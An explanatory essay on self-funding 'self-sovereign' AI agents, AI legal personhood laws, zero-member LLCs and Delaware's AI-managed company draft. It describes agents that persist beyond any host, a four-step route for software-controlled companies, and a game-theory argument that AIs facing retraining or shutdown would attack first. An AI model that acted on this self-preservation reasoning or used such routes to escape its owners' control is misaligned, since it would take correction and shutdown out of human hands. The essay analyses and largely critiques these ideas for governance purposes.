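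Many organisations delegate work to agents without being sure they can take it back. In the same survey, only 65% said they could halt an agent or revoke its access immediately. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) reviewed 30 agent products and found documented ways to pause or stop the agent in 20 of them. In the EY survey, 99% of organisations had dealt with at least one agent problem or near miss in the previous year, though EY did not ask how serious these were. It also did not ask whether any agent had kept its earnings or chosen its own goals, and an agent that signs contracts may still be working entirely for its owner.

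## Agents that could pay for their own operation

An ordinary AI agent stops when its owner stops paying for the model and the server it runs on. An agent that paid those bills itself could keep going without an owner. *Self-Sovereign Agent*, an April 2026 paper by Wenjie Qu and three co-authors, argues that such agents could soon be possible and that people should work out in advance how to govern them.

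### Four properties and four levels

Qu and colleagues define a self-sovereign agent by four properties. It works without real-time human supervision. It can obtain and spend enough resources to keep running without a fixed sponsor. It does not depend on any single host, so no one company can easily shut it down. It also adjusts its methods when prices, rules or customers change. None of these properties requires it to choose its own goals.

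Agents could acquire these properties one at a time, which gives four levels of independence:

| Level | What the agent can do | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks using accounts and money that a sponsor supplies | The sponsor |
| 2. Self-funding | Hold money and cover its own costs | The company that hosts it |
| 3. Persistent | Continue after losing any one host | Several hosts or governments acting together |
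| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Revise its own methods and software as conditions change | Several hosts or governments, if they can keep up with its changes |

### The break-even condition

An agent reaches the second level when the revenue it can expect over some period, such as a day or a week, is at least equal to what it costs to run:

expected revenue ≥ model use + tools + hosting + transaction fees + failed attempts

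Model use is what the agent pays for the language model it runs on. Tools are outside services it uses, such as a paid database. Hosting covers the rented computer and storage. Transaction fees are the charges for moving cryptocurrency, which an agent is likely to use because it can't easily open a bank account. The cost of failed attempts is the money it wastes on errors and on work that earns nothing.

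A hypothetical agent attempts 20 small jobs a day, such as tidying spreadsheets. Clients pay $10 for each job they accept. Every attempt costs the agent $4 in model use and 50 cents in tools, even if the client rejects the work. The agent also pays $6 a day for hosting and a 25-cent fee on each payment it receives.

| Per day | 12 jobs accepted | 12 accepted, model price halved | 8 jobs accepted | 8 accepted, model price halved |
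|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $120 | $120 | $80 | $80 |
| Model use on accepted jobs | $48 | $24 | $32 | $16 |
| Tools on accepted jobs | $6 | $6 | $4 | $4 |
| Hosting | $6 | $6 | $6 | $6 |
| Transaction fees | $3 | $3 | $2 | $2 |
| Failed attempts | $36 | $20 | $54 | $30 |
| Total cost | $99 | $59 | $98 | $58 |
| Profit or loss | +$21 | +$61 | −$18 | +$22 |

When clients reject more of the agent's work, its costs hardly change, because a rejected job takes as much effort as an accepted one. But its revenue falls by a third, which turns a $21 profit into an $18 loss. To break even, the agent needs clients to accept ten jobs a day at the original model price, or six at half that price.

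Cheaper models also help the agent's competitors. If other agents used the same models and bid the pay down from $10 to $5 a job, an agent with 12 accepted jobs a day and the cheaper model would make a profit of $1 a day. Competitors with owners could also survive a bad month more easily. A self-funding agent with $200 in reserve could lose $18 a day for only 11 days.

The price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than it has for any other transformative technology, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) put the cost of Fable 5.1 about 25% below that of Fable 5 for typical work, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a further cut two months later. But the total cost of running an agent may not fall with the price, because agent software such as OpenClaw can process a great deal of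 text on each task.

### What agents have earned

Qu and colleagues cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. Whether that would cover an agent's costs depends on the model it runs on. They report that MiniMax M2.5, a cheap model, can run continuously for about $1 an hour, or $168 a week. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the cost of a much more capable model at just under $6 an hour, or about $1,000 a week.

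Truth Terminal, a chatbot with an X account and a cryptocurrency wallet, has made far more. Andy Ayrey, a performance artist and researcher from New Zealand, created it. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent it a one-time grant of $50,000 in Bitcoin (The Defiant, *Sentient AI agent funded by Marc Andreessen adopts its own memecoin*). That October somebody launched a cryptocurrency called GOAT, and Truth Terminal endorsed it. Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* valued all the coins together at $450 million, which is the latest price multiplied by the number of coins. The bot could not spend that amount, but Walker (2025), in *An AI became a crypto millionaire*, reports that it did make millions.

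Truth Terminal could therefore pay its bills many times over, but it did not act alone. Blockworks reports that Ayrey approved its posts before they appeared. The Defiant describes the bot as largely independent but notes that its initial operators were still behind it. Its money came from a gift and a speculative craze, which few other agents could repeat. Qu and colleagues observe that most agents with their own wallets depend on issuing speculative coins, so a change in one platform's rules could end their income.

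The $50,000 gift would cover nearly a year of continuous operation for an agent that costs $6 an hour, and more than five years for one that costs $1 an hour, even if the agent earned nothing. A wealthy enthusiast could therefore start an independent agent before agents were profitable.

### Whether an agent could live on freelance work

Qu and colleagues rely heavily on a test called the Remote Labor Index to explain why agents can't yet support themselves. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes 240 projects collected from freelancers on Upwork, including architectural plans, animations and data analysis. An agent succeeds on a project if human evaluators judge that a reasonable client would accept its work and that it is at least as good as the original freelancer's. Qu and colleagues cite the best agent's success rate when the index came out, which was 2.5%.

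Agents have improved greatly since then. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a score of 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5. Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3% by November 2026, about twice the score of Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

That may be enough to break even. The Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project, and the freelancers' projects were worth $632.60 on average. An agent that spent the full $150 every time would break even if clients accepted about 24% of its work. Fable 5's acceptance rate was lower, while Fable 5.2's would be comfortably higher if it needed no more money and succeeded as often on expensive projects as on cheap ones. But a few large projects raise the average. Half of the projects were worth $200 or less, and an agent that spent $150 on each $200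 project would need clients to accept three quarters of its work.

The index also leaves out much of what freelancers do. The agents are given projects and don't have to find clients, and Scale Labs excluded work that requires direct contact with a client. A freelancer whose clients rejected 59% of the work would soon have trouble finding more. The index's measure of cost savings counts a failed project as saving the client nothing, but a self-funding agent would have to cover the cost of that failure.

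But a real agent could choose its jobs. Qu and colleagues point out that it would need to be profitable only in a narrow line of work, or only some of the time. Early successes on the index were concentrated in a few areas, such as sound effects, logos and report writing. The agent would have to know which jobs it does well, though, and the Center for AI Safety found that agents tend to overrate their own output. An automated judge built by the centre accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.3%. An agent might choose better by keeping a record of which jobs clients paid for.

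Many agents get most of the way through a task but don't finish it well enough. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on regular work at the research organisation Epoch AI, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The two best averaged 65% of the available marks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models, including newer ones, met the standard Epoch expects of employees. An owner can correct an agent's work before a client sees it. A self-funding agent would have to pay someone to do that, perhaps through a service like RentaHuman, where agents already hire people for physical tasks. Its revenue would then have to cover those wages as well as its other costs.

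Agents are also learning to spend money well. *Import AI 481* (Clark, 2026) describes a test that gave agents $10, $50 or $200 to spend on computing and data for each of 21 machine-learning tasks. Stronger agents reliably got better results when they had more to spend. But the researchers supplied the money, and no agent had to earn it back.

### Why a developer might release one

The most obvious motive for developing such an agent is profit, but a developer profits only by keeping some claim on the agent's earnings. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements. In the first, the agent keeps everything and the developer gets nothing. In the second, the two share a wallet, so the developer can collect the earnings but can also halt the agent by emptying it. In the third, the agent keeps one wallet for running costs and pays a share of any surplus into another that the developer can use.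 Qu and colleagues expect the arrangements that pay developers to appear first.

They also argue that an independent agent is a better investment, because it would still have income if one platform suspended its account. This is a good reason to sell through several platforms, but a developer could do that and keep the power to stop the agent. A developer who gave up that power could not correct an agent that began to lose money or break the law.

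Qu and colleagues warn that an agent built to earn steadily might drift into spam or fraud if these paid better than honest work. They think training it to respect the law would make this less likely but could not rule it out. The developer might then be liable for the harm. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability suit over a teenager's suicide proceed against a chatbot's developers.

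Legal risk matters less to people who don't want money. *The Agent Economy* describes an ideal in which agents are economic peers of humans, own assets and bear their own costs. Someone who shared that ideal might release an agent to advance it, and others might do so as an experiment. Qu and colleagues compare this with the beginnings of the World Wide Web, the free-software project GNU, and Bitcoin. But only Bitcoin, whose creator disappeared, resembles an agent that its developer deliberately abandons. Tim Berners-Lee and Richard Stallman worked publicly on the Web and GNU for decades.

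### Whether central control could prevent them

Qu and colleagues claim that control by cloud companies, platforms and governments would affect how common self-sovereign agents are, but not whether they exist. They reason that agents could operate across several providers or countries, and that the law will not deter everyone who might release one. They seem right that such an agent could exist somewhere, because no rule stops everyone.

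But keeping an agent running is much harder than starting one. In April 2026 Qu and colleagues accepted that no fully self-sovereign agent existed, and attributed this partly to the difficulty of earning enough. Controls can make this harder by raising an agent's costs or driving away its customers. If controls made every line of work unprofitable, agents could keep running only until their savings and gifts ran out. Central control would then determine both how many such agents exist and how long they last.

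Lee and colleagues' definition of an AI society requires large numbers of agents and sustained interaction, and a few agents in hiding would have neither. An agent that hid from the authorities would also be hard for customers to find. Qu and colleagues argue that even rare agents could do a great deal of damage, as early malware did. That is a good reason to worry about crime, but it does not suggest that a society would form.

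A few agents might become many, however, because a profitable agent could pay for others. To prevent an AI society, a government would have to keep most self-funding agents from making a profit, though it would not have to find every one.

### Remedies aimed at an agent's money

Qu and colleagues suggest making it harder for fully automated customers to buy what they need. Providers could look for unusual patterns in automated purchases of computing, charge more when no human takes part, or ask for proof that a human is involved in sensitive settings. A charge of $1.50 per attempted job would cost the agent in the earlier example $30 a day and turn its $21 profit into a $9 loss.

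The charge would also hurt a small business whose agent did the same work. A fairer rule would exempt any agent that could show a signed permission from an identified owner, which some payment systems already support. An agent without an owner could not show one unless someone signed for it. Some people would probably sell their signatures, much as some now let criminals use their bank accounts, so the rule would work only if signing made a person responsible for what the agent did.

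Courts could also freeze or seize an agent's funds, which would harm an agent living on savings much more than one that spends its income as it arrives. The authorities would need legal grounds. In the United States, the government can sue property instead of its owner, as in *United States v. $124,700 in U.S. Currency*, but it generally has to connect the property with a crime. An agent that earned its money honestly would be safe from such a suit unless legislators made it illegal for agents to fund themselves.

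Qu and colleagues also consider giving agents limited legal personhood, so that victims could sue an agent for its assets. They warn that full personhood could let developers escape blame, and would keep some liability for anyone who materially helps to deploy such an agent or benefits from it. This liability is easiest to enforce against developers who take a share of the earnings, since the payments leave a record. A developer who acted anonymously and took no earnings would be much harder to find. The agent might also have changed so much since its release that nobody could trace a harmful act to the original design.

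Hosting companies are easier to find, and liability would give them a reason to care who their customers are. The host in the earlier example collects $6 a day from the agent, or $2,190 a year. If the law made the host liable for harm by ownerless agents, and each agent carried a 1% chance per year of a $1 million judgment, the host's expected loss would be $10,000 a year per agent. It would do better to refuse the agent or insist on an owner's name. If the liability were too high, hosts might also turn away small developers whose agents did have owners. Hosts in other countries might accept the ownerless agents, but the customers and donors who kept those agents solvent would often live where the law did apply. If liability extended to them, someone who gave $50,000 to an unsupervised bot might have to pay for the damage it did.

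## Whether the law should recognise AI systems as persons

An agent with its own cryptocurrency wallet can spend the money in it but does not legally own that money. The agent could not sue to recover the money if someone stole it, or to enforce a contract with a hosting company that took a year's payment and switched it off the next day. To sue, it would need legal personhood, which is the capacity to hold legal rights and duties. Companies have this status, but several American states have passed laws to keep AI systems from getting it.

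### What a corporation can do

An incorporated bakery can buy ovens, sign a lease and sue its flour supplier in its own name. It survives its founder's death. If it fails, its creditors can usually take what the company owns but not the founder's house, a protection called limited liability. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* (Kalantry, 2025) follows the legal scholar Jessica Berg in explaining that the law allows this because incorporation lets people pool their money and gives people the company harms an entity to sue. A corporation therefore has rights because they are useful to people, and lawmakers can limit those rights where they are not useful.

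In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) distinguish companies, which are juristic persons, from humans, who are natural persons and have rights because of what they are. They trace the distinction to a 1250 commentary on church law, in which Pope Innocent IV accepted that monasteries had certain rights, but not the kind that belong to beings with souls. Someone could argue for recognising AI systems as either kind of person. Most practical proposals treat them like companies, which avoids the question of whether AI systems have feelings or deserve rights for their own sake.

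Lawyers disagree about what makes something a legal person. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) contrasts two theories. Under the orthodox theory, anything that holds legal rights or duties is a person. Under the philosopher Visa Kurki's "bundle theory", a person is something that has enough of a long list of legal powers and protections. Infants are persons and can sue through a guardian, but they generally cannot be charged with crimes. American courts once punished enslaved people for crimes while mostly denying that they were persons. If personhood is a bundle, a legislature could let an AI agent own a bank account and sign contracts without letting it vote, marry or refuse to be switched off.

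### Why self-governing agents would want it

Suppose a population of agents has stopped working for its owners and buys and sells used cameras for its own benefit. The agents could deal with one another without courts, by using software that releases a payment only when the goods arrive and by shunning cheats. Dealing with humans would be harder, because a landlord would hesitate to lease the agents a warehouse if there were no tenant to sue for the rent, and a bank would not lend to a borrower the law does not recognise. If the agents bought servers, a human or company would have to be the legal owner, and that owner could sell them.

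Personhood would also expose AI agents to government oversight and legal claims. A legal person has a name and an address for court papers, owes taxes and can lose its assets in a lawsuit. A government that registered agents as persons would know far more about them than about agents that keep their money in anonymous wallets. Recognition could therefore make an AI society easier to govern, as well as richer and more secure.

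### The exclusion laws so far

Since 2022, legislators in 12 states have introduced bills that deny AI systems personhood, declare them not conscious, or both, according to AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). Four states had enacted such laws by 1 September 2026.

| State | What the measure does | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Forbids granting personhood to AI, animals, nature or objects | Law since 2022 |
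| North Dakota | Defines "person" for the purposes of state law | Law since 2023 |
| Utah | Forbids government bodies to grant or recognise personhood in AI and many other nonhuman things | Law since 2024; a court challenge was pending in June |
| Tennessee | Excludes AI and all machines from the word "person" in state law | Law since April 2026 |
| Oklahoma | Would deny personhood to AI and other objects | Passed the House 94 to 2 in March, then stalled |
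| Ohio | Would declare AI non-sentient and deny it personhood, property and company office | In a House committee |
| Kentucky | Would deny AI personhood and stop people using it to escape criminal liability | Announced in September, not enacted |

Of the four laws, Idaho's and Utah's forbid recognition outright, while North Dakota's and Tennessee's define "person". North Dakota's began as a ban that would have covered even corporations and government bodies, but Liebman points out that legislators removed the prohibition and left only a definition for interpreting the state code. Legilist's *SB 837* records that Tennessee's original bill would also have defined "life" and "natural person", but the Senate narrowed it on 6 April. FastDemocracy lists the votes on the bill as 26 to 6 and 93 to 2.

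The last action listed in Legilist's *HB 3546* for Oklahoma's bill is a move on 21 April to the calendar of bills awaiting a floor vote. The legislature's session ended in May, and AI Frontiers does not count Oklahoma among the states with a law. Ohio's bill was still in committee on 22 November, according to the Ohio General Assembly's page *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood*. It will lapse when the two-year session finishes at the end of December unless both chambers pass it first. Kentucky's proposal is a plan by Adrielle Camuel, a Democrat, which James (2026) reported in September in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*. Kentucky's next regular session opens in January 2027.

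These laws changed little when they took effect, because no American state treated AI systems as persons. AI Frontiers argues that the laws mainly stop judges from recognising AI personhood, but judges seemed unlikely to do that. Liebman describes how American courts have refused personhood to chimpanzees and elephants and repeatedly said that such decisions belong to legislatures.

### Why the sponsors want them

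The first exclusion law, in Idaho, mostly concerned nonhuman entities other than AI. Its sponsor, Tammy Nichols, warned colleagues about orangutans with rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. Deseret News reported that Nichols also believed there was a national push to give nonhuman entities personhood to limit access to natural resources. The sponsor in Utah, Walt Brooks, told legislators that "a person is a person, and a tree is not".

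Other sponsors wanted to protect the special status of humans, often for religious reasons. Nichols told Kalantry that natural rights come from human dignity and the Creator, "not algorithms". Thaddeus Claggett, who introduced Ohio's bill, has cited the doctrine that only humans bear God's image, and said a talking donkey would still not be human. In the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Maynard AI Safeguards Pass First Committee* (2026), the sponsor Cody Maynard said machines must never rise to the status of the people they were built to serve.

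The most common practical reason for denying AI personhood is to keep people responsible for what their AI does. Maynard told SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* that companies should not be able to shift blame for accidents onto their AI. AI Humanist's *What is a person?* reports that Claggett wants to rule out the defence that "it wasn't me, the AI did it". *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility* (Buczek, 2026) describes the aim of Camuel's proposal as ensuring that nobody escapes criminal responsibility by using AI to commit a crime.

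Few sponsors mention anything like an AI society. Tennessee's sponsors come closest. In Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), they pointed to AI systems that companies had appointed as chief executives and chatbots that people had tried to run for public office. In North Dakota, Cole Christensen feared that people would use AI to replace elected government. He told Bloomberg Law, in *Conspiracy Theories Give a Boost to State Efforts to Tackle AI*, that groups such as the World Economic Forum wanted to "phase out Congress". There is no good evidence of such a plan, and a definition of "person" would do little to stop one.

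### What Ohio's bill would block

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* is more detailed than any of the four enacted laws, and some of its provisions would hinder an AI society much more than others.

Its best-known provision declares AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes" under state law. This would do almost nothing to prevent an autonomous AI society, since agents don't need feelings to govern themselves. The ban on marrying AI systems is just as irrelevant.

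The property provision matters most. It would prevent an AI system from owning or controlling land, financial accounts, intellectual property or digital assets, and would assign everything associated with the system to whoever is responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. The camera-trading agents' savings would then legally belong to a human or a company, even if that owner had stopped giving them instructions long ago. But the bill does not specify who gets the money if one company developed an agent, another deployed it and a third operates it. A court order also would not move coins from a wallet if no human has the key.

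Another provision would void any appointment of an AI system as an officer, director or manager of a company, so that agents could not get around the property rule by running a company that owned things for them. People could evade this provision by appointing a human director who signs whatever the agents recommend. But the agents would still depend on that director, who could refuse to sign or take the assets for themselves.

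The liability provisions would work indirectly, by making the owner or user who directed or employed an AI system responsible for harm it caused. Developers could also be liable for defects. Owners would have to keep "proper oversight and control" of any system that could reasonably be expected to affect people's welfare, property or safety. This is the closest the bill comes to a duty not to let agents govern themselves. The bill counts anyone who creates an AI system as an owner, so a developer could not escape the duty by abandoning the agent. But the bill sets no fines and names no regulator to check whether owners comply, so a court would usually consider the matter only after someone had suffered harm and sued.

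The bill would therefore make an AI society in Ohio poor and legally insecure, but it would not make running one illegal. The enacted laws do even less, and none of them forbids releasing an agent that keeps what it earns. A state could therefore refuse to recognise AI systems as persons and still permit a population of ownerless agents by default.

### Whether the laws are premature or too broad

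Tony Rost, who runs an organisation concerned with AI consciousness, objects in *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, published in The Regulatory Review, that none of the bills expires or requires legislators to review the science. Rost cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30 percent that AI systems will have some form of inner experience within a decade. Rost thinks the bills may well be right about today's systems but would have the same wording if they were wrong. A ten-year expiry date would fix this, as would a rule requiring a review after a major new finding from a body such as the National Academies.

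Rost overstates the problem by claiming that the laws permanently close the question, since a later legislature can repeal any of them by an ordinary vote. But repeal takes effort, and a law can discourage people from studying a question. Rost's example is a 1996 amendment that barred the US Centers for Disease Control from using certain funds to promote gun control. It did not forbid research on gun violence, yet funding for that research fell by 96 percent. The comparison is loose, because Congress controlled the agency's budget and the states do not control most research on AI.

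The objection that a legislature cannot settle a scientific question is stronger. Alexander and Simon (2025), in *Ohio's AI personhood ban risks outlawing the future*, compare AI systems with animals. The law does not let people marry animals, but it does not need to declare that animals have no feelings. Supporters of the Ohio bill could answer that the bill only tells courts how to treat AI systems, much as the law treats a company as a person though nobody believes it is one. If so, the bill could deny personhood without mentioning consciousness, as Tennessee's law does.

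Alexander and Simon also think the bill defines AI too broadly. Its definition covers any system that can simulate humanlike cognitive functions, which might include a brain implant that restores memory, and they ask whether a patient with one could still legally marry. The bill seems unlikely to prevent this, because it denies personhood to the AI system, not the patient, and its definition of a person includes every natural person. But the broad definition is a problem for property, where the same rule would apply to a spreadsheet assistant and to a future agent that had supported itself for years.

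Kalantry instead criticises the sponsors for having no consistent idea of what a person is. If only humans can be persons, corporations should not be, yet Idaho and Utah both expressly keep corporate personhood. The inconsistency is real, but a legislator could easily resolve it by saying that companies are persons because they serve people, and that AI systems are not because nobody has shown that making them persons would serve people.

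### Who pays when an agent causes harm

People on both sides of the debate say they want someone to be held responsible for the harm AI systems cause. AI Frontiers argues that when a very capable agent injures someone on its own initiative, the victim may be unable to prove that any human was at fault, but could at least sue the agent if it were a legal person with its own assets. An agent with goals might also behave better if it could lose money, which is part of the wider case for AI rights as a safety measure.

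Kalantry fears the opposite. Companies shield the people behind them, so if an AI system were a legal person, its developers might claim that victims could sue only the AI, which usually has no money. Lawmakers could require it to carry insurance, but nobody yet knows how much harm to insure against. Courts can make owners who have abused the corporate form pay their company's debts, which is called "piercing the corporate veil", but courts seldom do this.

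Suppose an AI agent with $20,000 of its own deletes a client's records and causes $500,000 of damage. How much the client can recover depends on the liability rule and on whether anyone can find the developer.

| Rule | Developer is known and can pay | Nobody can find the developer |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is not a person, and the developer pays if at fault | $500,000 with proof of fault, otherwise nothing | Nothing |
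| The agent is not a person, and the developer always pays | $500,000 | Nothing |
| The agent is a person, and the developer is not liable | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| The agent is a person with $250,000 of insurance, and the developer is not liable | $270,000 | $270,000 |
| The agent is a person, and the developer also pays if at fault | $500,000 with proof of fault, otherwise $20,000 | $20,000 |

Personhood leaves the client worse off when it replaces the developer's liability, as Kalantry fears. But a legislature can create a legal person without shielding anyone from liability. In most American states, an ordinary business partnership is a separate legal entity that can own property and be sued, and its partners still have to pay its debts. Critics of AI personhood are objecting to limited liability, which is a common but not a necessary feature of legal personhood.

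Even without the liability shield, personhood adds little for victims when the developer is known. Making developers pay regardless of fault would help them more. California has taken a smaller step in that direction with a law that, as Kalantry describes it, stops defendants in civil cases from arguing that the AI acted autonomously. The state did not have to settle whether AI is a person to do this. Michael Froomkin, a law professor quoted by SAN, thinks states would help victims more by clarifying whether a chatbot is a product or a service, since the liability rules for the two are very different.

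The case for legal personhood is strongest when no human is left to sue, as would happen in an autonomous AI society. Even then, a victim would have to work out which agent did the harm, and this would be difficult because an agent can run as a thousand copies or split into several versions overnight. The agent would also need enough money to be worth suing. But agents rich enough to compensate their victims could also buy influence, and Hoel and Aguirre warn that almost any rights for AI could gradually disempower humans. They recommend that every AI system be registered and controlled by a natural person, which would solve the liability problem by ruling out ownerless agents.

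### Europe's proposal for electronic persons

Years before the American laws, the European Parliament also considered AI personhood as a way to deal with liability. On 16 February 2017 it passed a resolution on civil law rules for robotics, by 396 votes to 123 with 85 abstentions. The resolution asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to study several ways of compensating people harmed by robots, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. One long-term option was to give the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused.

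More than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics signed an open letter against this option in April 2018. They argued that the Parliament had overestimated what robots could do, and that neither existing model of personhood suited a robot. A robot with a status like a human's might claim rights such as dignity, while one with a status like a company's would need people to represent and direct it. The argument about companies is less convincing now that agents can run a shop, but the experts were right that European law did not yet need a new kind of person.

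The Commission never proposed electronic personhood. An expert group it had appointed concluded in 2019 that autonomous systems did not need legal personality, because people and organisations could and should answer for any harm the systems caused. The Parliament then reversed its position, writing in an October 2020 resolution that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience.

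The EU has changed its liability rules instead. A 2024 directive treats software as a product, so a manufacturer can owe compensation for a defect even if it was not careless. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025 for lack of agreement. European victims therefore still need a human or a company to sue, and the law offers them little if an AI agent has neither behind it.

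### Companies under software control

Agents might not need personhood of their own if they could control a company that already has it. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, explained how in a 2014 article, *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*. An LLC, or limited liability company, is a flexible American form of business whose owners are called members. Bayern's method has four steps:

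1. A person sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The person adopts an operating agreement, the company's internal rules, under which the company does whatever a particular piece of software decides.
3. The person transfers money or other property to the company.
4. The person resigns, leaving a company with no members.

Under the model statute that Bayern relied on, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern argued that the operating agreement can override this rule. The company would then continue indefinitely as a legal person, owning property and signing contracts as the software directed, although the software would have no legal personhood of its own.

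Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes on AI, replied in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) that courts were unlikely to accept this reading of the statutes. Legislators wrote the rules on empty companies to help businesses survive an owner's death or departure, not to free software from human control. Lynn LoPucki, a law professor, took the idea more seriously in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) and found it alarming, because criminals could use such companies and governments would struggle to stop them while states and countries compete for registration fees.

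No court appears to have ruled on a company of this kind. Scherer's objection seems right as a prediction, since a judge would have good reason to look for a way to dissolve an ownerless company that held a lot of money. But somebody would first have to bring the case, and a company that paid its bills might give nobody a reason to sue. People who wanted to avoid the legal doubt could keep a human member who had promised never to interfere. The software's independence would then be less secure, because that member could break the promise.

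The four enacted exclusion laws do little to prevent this. They deny personhood to AI systems, but the person in Bayern's scheme is the company. AI Frontiers notes that the laws don't address whether non-persons may run companies. Ohio's ban on AI managers would address this, but probably only for companies formed in Ohio. American courts generally apply the law of the state where a company was formed to questions about its management, so people could form the company elsewhere and do business in Ohio.

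### Delaware's company with an AI manager

Delaware, where nearly 2.3 million businesses are registered, may let AI agents run companies. Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft dated 2 June, would create a type of company called the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC. An AI agent would manage the company, which could own property, sue and be sued, and carry on any lawful business except banking. AI agents already do much of this management work informally. Quinn's *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026) describes an agent called Luna that sets prices, chooses stock and hires employees at a San Francisco shop.

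The draft would require every AIC to have exactly one member, which could be a human or an ordinary company but not another AIC. The member would have to give the AIC enough capital and could change the agent's training and abilities at any time. During a 30-month trial, a committee of state officials, lawyers and AI experts would decide which companies could take part. Each applicant would have to swear that it was able to terminate its agent, and officials could suspend a company or ask a court to dissolve it.

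The draft also addresses how to prove what a machine knew or intended, a problem that has troubled liability lawyers. A court would presume that the agent knew every fact it held or could work out, and that it intended the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its acts. Victims could therefore sue the AIC without examining the model's internal workings. The member would be liable for the company's debts only if it had failed to provide enough capital or had used the company for fraud or a wilful violation of the law. Whether victims would be better off depends mostly on the minimum capital, which the draft leaves Delaware's Secretary of State to set.

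Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, argue that banning companies run by AI would drive them offshore, beyond the reach of any court, and that it is better to have them where officials can watch them. Both have a stake in the plan. Nay runs Norm Ai, the company leading the public-private partnership behind it, and Patibanda-Sanchez is the Secretary of State who would chair the committee. Their argument is plausible for businesses that want American customers and bank accounts, which have a reason to register, but an agent that wanted to avoid supervision could still go offshore.

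Hoel and Aguirre see the proposal as giving an AI agent a corporation's rights in practice. That is true of day-to-day business, but an agent is still a delegate if its owner can retrain it or switch it off. The draft defines artificial intelligence as a system that works toward "human-defined objectives", which would seem to exclude an agent that chose its own. A thousand AICs trading with one another would still be a delegated population, although they would have unusually strong legal status.

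A few changes would be enough to make AICs more independent. An ordinary Delaware LLC may be the member of an AIC, and if Bayern is right, software could control that LLC too. The committee could refuse such an applicant during the trial, but legislators would need to rule out this arrangement before making the form permanent. An AIC has perpetual duration under the draft, so it could also keep operating after an owner who was content to collect the profits had stopped overseeing it.

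Delaware has not permitted any of this yet. Quinn reported on 19 November that nobody had introduced the bill, which would need the votes of three fifths of the members of each chamber to pass. Quinn also reported that the bill would exempt many of the companies' records from the state's freedom of information law. In October James Comer, who chairs the US House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

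## Arguments for granting AIs rights or self-government

Some writers want lawmakers to grant AIs rights instead of passing exclusion laws. Some argue that people would be safer if AIs had something to lose. Another argument is that some AIs may have interests of their own, in which case people would need a good reason to control them. Either argument could succeed without the other, because the safety argument doesn't require AIs to feel anything and the moral argument applies even to harmless AIs. But showing that AIs should have some rights would not by itself show that they should govern themselves.

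### A game between humans and AIs

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) makes the safety argument about future AIs whose goals partly conflict with those of humans. These AIs can anticipate how people will react to them and are strong enough that either side might win a fight. Under present law, such an AI would belong to the company that made it. The company would want to retrain or replace it, because an AI that shares 80% of its owner's goals is worth more than one that shares 40%. The AI would have reason to resist, since it could not achieve its goals once replaced, and the police and courts would side with the owner. Each side would therefore have a reason to disable the other first.

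In the model, humans and AIs each choose either to attack the other side or to leave it alone. Switching off or retraining the AIs counts as an attack. The payoffs are invented, and only their order matters.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | AIs 1,000, humans 1,000 | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | AIs 3,000, humans 3,000 |

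If humans leave the AIs alone, the AIs get 3,000 for doing the same and 5,000 for attacking. If humans attack, the AIs get nothing for holding back and 1,000 for attacking. The AIs do better by attacking in both cases, and humans face the same payoffs. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although both could have had 3,000 by leaving each other alone.

Threatening to punish the AIs would not help, because an AI that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose. A law against deleting AIs might help a little. Suppose humans kept the AIs working for them but treated them well enough that the AIs' payoff was 1,500 and humans' was 3,500. The AIs would do better by obeying than by fighting, and humans would do better than by leaving them alone. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division could give the AIs more than the 1,000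 they would get by fighting and humans more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone. Humans would also be tempted to take the concession back, because they would lose as much from it as the AIs gained.

### How trade changes the payoffs

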